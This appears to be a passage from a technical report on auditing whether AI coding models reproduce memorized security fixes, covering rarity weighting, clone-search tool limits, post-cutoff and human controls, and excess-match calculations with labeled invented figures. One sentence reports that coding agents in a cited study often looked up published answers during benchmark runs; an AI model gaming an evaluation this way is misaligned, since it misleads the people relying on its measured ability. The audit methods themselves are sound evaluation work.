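If a model that remembers a fix always reproduces the detail (*r* = 1), a check that half of independent authors would write has a weight of 1, and a constant that one in a thousand would choose has a weight of about 10. The auditor can add weights only for details that vary independently. Two constants from the same protocol specification, for example, should count once.

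MVP already uses rarity in a limited way. It gives each statement a value of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of times the statement occurs in the program being searched. If a signature's total value is too high, MVP removes the statements least closely connected to the change.

An auditor couldn't use *n* directly, because a check may occur only once in a program and still be the obvious repair. The auditor should instead compare the fix with other fixes for similar flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible starting point, a set of 1,033 reusable patterns extracted from 2,710 fixing commits, with a record of which vulnerabilities support each pattern. Thirteen vulnerabilities in different Python projects support one pattern, in which outside data reaches a shell command without proper quoting. A fix that quotes the data would therefore be weak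 evidence of memorization.

Clone search tools discard much of the evidence that a contamination audit would weight most heavily. MVP and MOVERY both remove comments, and MVP replaces most strings with a symbol. MVP keeps format specifiers because one patch changed only `protos=%s` to `protos=%490s`. If a model wrote the same 490, that would be stronger evidence of memorization, unless the number could be derived from the buffer size.

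MOVERY also skips lines with fewer than 15 characters after removing spaces. The invented check has 20 characters on one line, but if a developer put the `return` on its own line, the check would become two lines of 11 and 9 characters, and MOVERY would ignore the whole fix.

Unrelated edits in the same patch would also get high weights. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues try to separate these edits from the security fix, and Shen and colleagues removed them from PatchBench's reference patches. An auditor should therefore keep a separate copy of the original patch.

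The auditor could find these edits by adapting a test that Wu, Eykholt and colleagues use on new patches. They run the attack on the patched program, where it must fail, and then undo the patch and confirm that the attack works again. Undoing one hunk at a time would show which hunks aren't needed to stop that attack. Some of those hunks might still stop a different attack, so a person would have to review them.

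Anthropic has tried a version of this weighting in its screen, using a language model to estimate how strongly each overlap suggests memorization. Numerical weights based on independent fixes are a proposal.

### Controls for origin

To find out where the matches came from, an auditor has four possible controls.

The easiest check is to test the same model on flaws whose fixes appeared after its training cutoff. Researchers have tried this on security flaws and general bugs, though Lee and colleagues had only 15 flaws from before a cutoff and 15 from after it.

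The relevant date is when any version of the fix first became public. For a flaw in the Linux file system XFS, developers published an incomplete check 18 days before the complete fix, and both dates may differ from the date of the security advisory. The gap can also be years, as with the Lua flaw, which has a 2014 identifier but which Redis fixed in its own copy in September 2020. An auditor testing a model with a 2019 cutoff might assume the model had not seen the Redis fix, although it could have learned Lua's own fix. Signature tools could help by searching older code for patched copies of the code containing each supposedly new flaw. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) uses projects' change histories to recognize such copies.

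A closely matched model that never trained on the fixes gives a cleaner comparison, because both models attempt the same tasks. Meeus and colleagues have made this comparison for ordinary functions. For vulnerability detection, Evertz and colleagues leaked 20% of the test data into fine-tuning, and the F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11. *BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) also injected test material and found that the gain disappeared on records that did not overlap with the training data. Neither experiment involved writing fixes, and this control has so far only been proposed for that task.

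Human programmers could serve as another control. The auditor would give several of them the same code and crash report as the model, without access to the published patch, and count how often their fixes match that patch. Teachers checking for plagiarism have a similar baseline in the programs of students who worked alone, but for security fixes this is only a proposal. The human rate is also an imperfect substitute for *q*, because models that haven't seen the patch may match it more or less often than people do.

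Logs can rule out retrieval. Jain checked them for Cursor and found that agents had often looked up the answer. Shen and colleagues report disabling web search for the PatchBench runs but don't say whether they did the same for the SEC-bench runs, which produced nearly all of the close matches.

### Calculating the excess matches

Suppose an audit finds that 25% of a model's fixes match the developers' on exposed tasks, whose fixes were public before the cutoff, and 15% match on comparable unexposed ones. Then

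excess = 25% − 15% = 10 percentage points

share of matches due to exposure = 10 / 25 = 40%

If the two groups are comparable, about 40% of the matches on exposed tasks occurred because of exposure, and the rest would have occurred without it.

Some of that 60% may still come from memory, because a model can remember a fix that it would also have worked out. Suppose the model remembers a fraction *p* of the fixes, always reproduces those, and matches the others 15% of the time. Then

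0.25 = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.15

which gives *p* = 11.8%. In this case, memory produced 47% of the matches but was necessary for only 40%.

Detector errors also affect the result. If 5 percentage points of each group's matches are false, the true rates are 20% and 10%. The excess is still 10 points, but the share rises to 50%. If the detector misses the same proportion of true matches in both groups, the excess shrinks but the share stays the same.

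A breakdown by type could show where the excess is. These invented figures are for 100 tasks in each group:

| Kind of match | Exposed | Unexposed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard guard, Type-1 or Type-2 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Standard guard, Type-3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Any type, with a rare detail | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The auditor could flag the seven fixes with rare details as probably memorized. The other three excess matches are somewhere among 18 standard guards.

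### When the unexposed tasks are harder

The 40% figure depends on the two groups being equally hard. Suppose the model repairs 90% of the exposed flaws but 60% of the unexposed ones, and only working patches can match. On the unexposed tasks, 15 of every 60 working patches match, or 25%. If working patches in the exposed group would match at the same rate without memorization, 22.5% of the exposed tasks would produce a match anyway (0.25 × 90%). The excess then falls from 10 points to 2.5, and the share of matches due to exposure from 40% to 10%.

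This correction may go too far. Memory could be part of the reason the model repaired 90% of the exposed flaws, in which case adjusting for the higher success rate would remove some of the effect the auditor wants to measure. The answer depends on how many exposed flaws the model would have repaired without having seen their fixes:

| Repair rate on exposed tasks without memory | Expected matches | Excess in points | Share due to exposure |
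|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15.0% | 10.0 | 40% |
| 70% | 17.5% | 7.5 | 30% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 2.5 | 10% |

An older model whose training ended before any of the fixes appeared could help narrow this range. If its patches match on 20% of the exposed tasks and 14% of the unexposed ones, there is a 6-point difference between the groups even without exposure. Subtracting this from the original 10 points leaves 4, or 16% of the newer model's matches. This assumes that the difference unrelated to exposure is the same for both models, which may not hold if the older one is much weaker.

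Tasks can also differ in ways that repair rates don't show, such as the number of plausible fixes. The auditor should therefore match the exposed and unexposed groups by type of flaw, fix length, number of hunks and distance between the crash and the fix. For example, treating PatchBench as the unexposed group for SEC-bench would attribute 95% to 100% of the agents' close matches to exposure, although the two benchmarks differ in much more than exposure.

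### Cost, closed training data and small samples

Comparing a few hundred patches costs little, and larger searches can save time as FIRE does, by using quick tests to discard unlikely matches before running slower ones. Most of an audit's cost would be for running agents, paying people to judge or write fixes, and training matched models. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 to run 11 agents on 213 tasks, or less than $3 per attempt. At that rate, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $2,800. An auditor who can't afford to train a model can still report matches by type, estimate precision, and compare tasks from before and after the cutoff.

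When training data is secret, an outsider can't confirm that a model saw any particular fix. Evertz and colleagues label leakage "likely present" when the test data was online before the cutoff of a model that trained on web-scale data. With that label, the excess measures the effect of a fix having been public, and the effect of training on it may be larger. If only 70% of the fixes labeled this way were in the training data, a 10-point excess over the whole group would mean about 14 points for the fixes that were. The company that trained the model could search its data to check which fixes were included.

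Comparable tasks may be the scarcest resource. With 100 tasks in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point excess runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the audit couldn't rule out an excess of zero. With 500 in each, it runs from 5 to 15. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues verified 2,710 fixing commits for serious vulnerabilities disclosed from 2022 to 2026, or roughly 50 a month. Collecting 500 unexposed fixes at that pace would take about ten months, and many would lack a working test or a good match among the exposed tasks.

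Running each task several times gives a more precise estimate of its match rate, but doesn't replace additional tasks. With a small sample, the auditor can still examine individual fixes for rare details. If none of 60 unexposed fixes reproduces a rare detail from its developer patch, the true rate of such coincidences is probably below 5%. Finding these details in several exposed fixes would then be good evidence of exposure, even if the overall match rates were too uncertain to compare.
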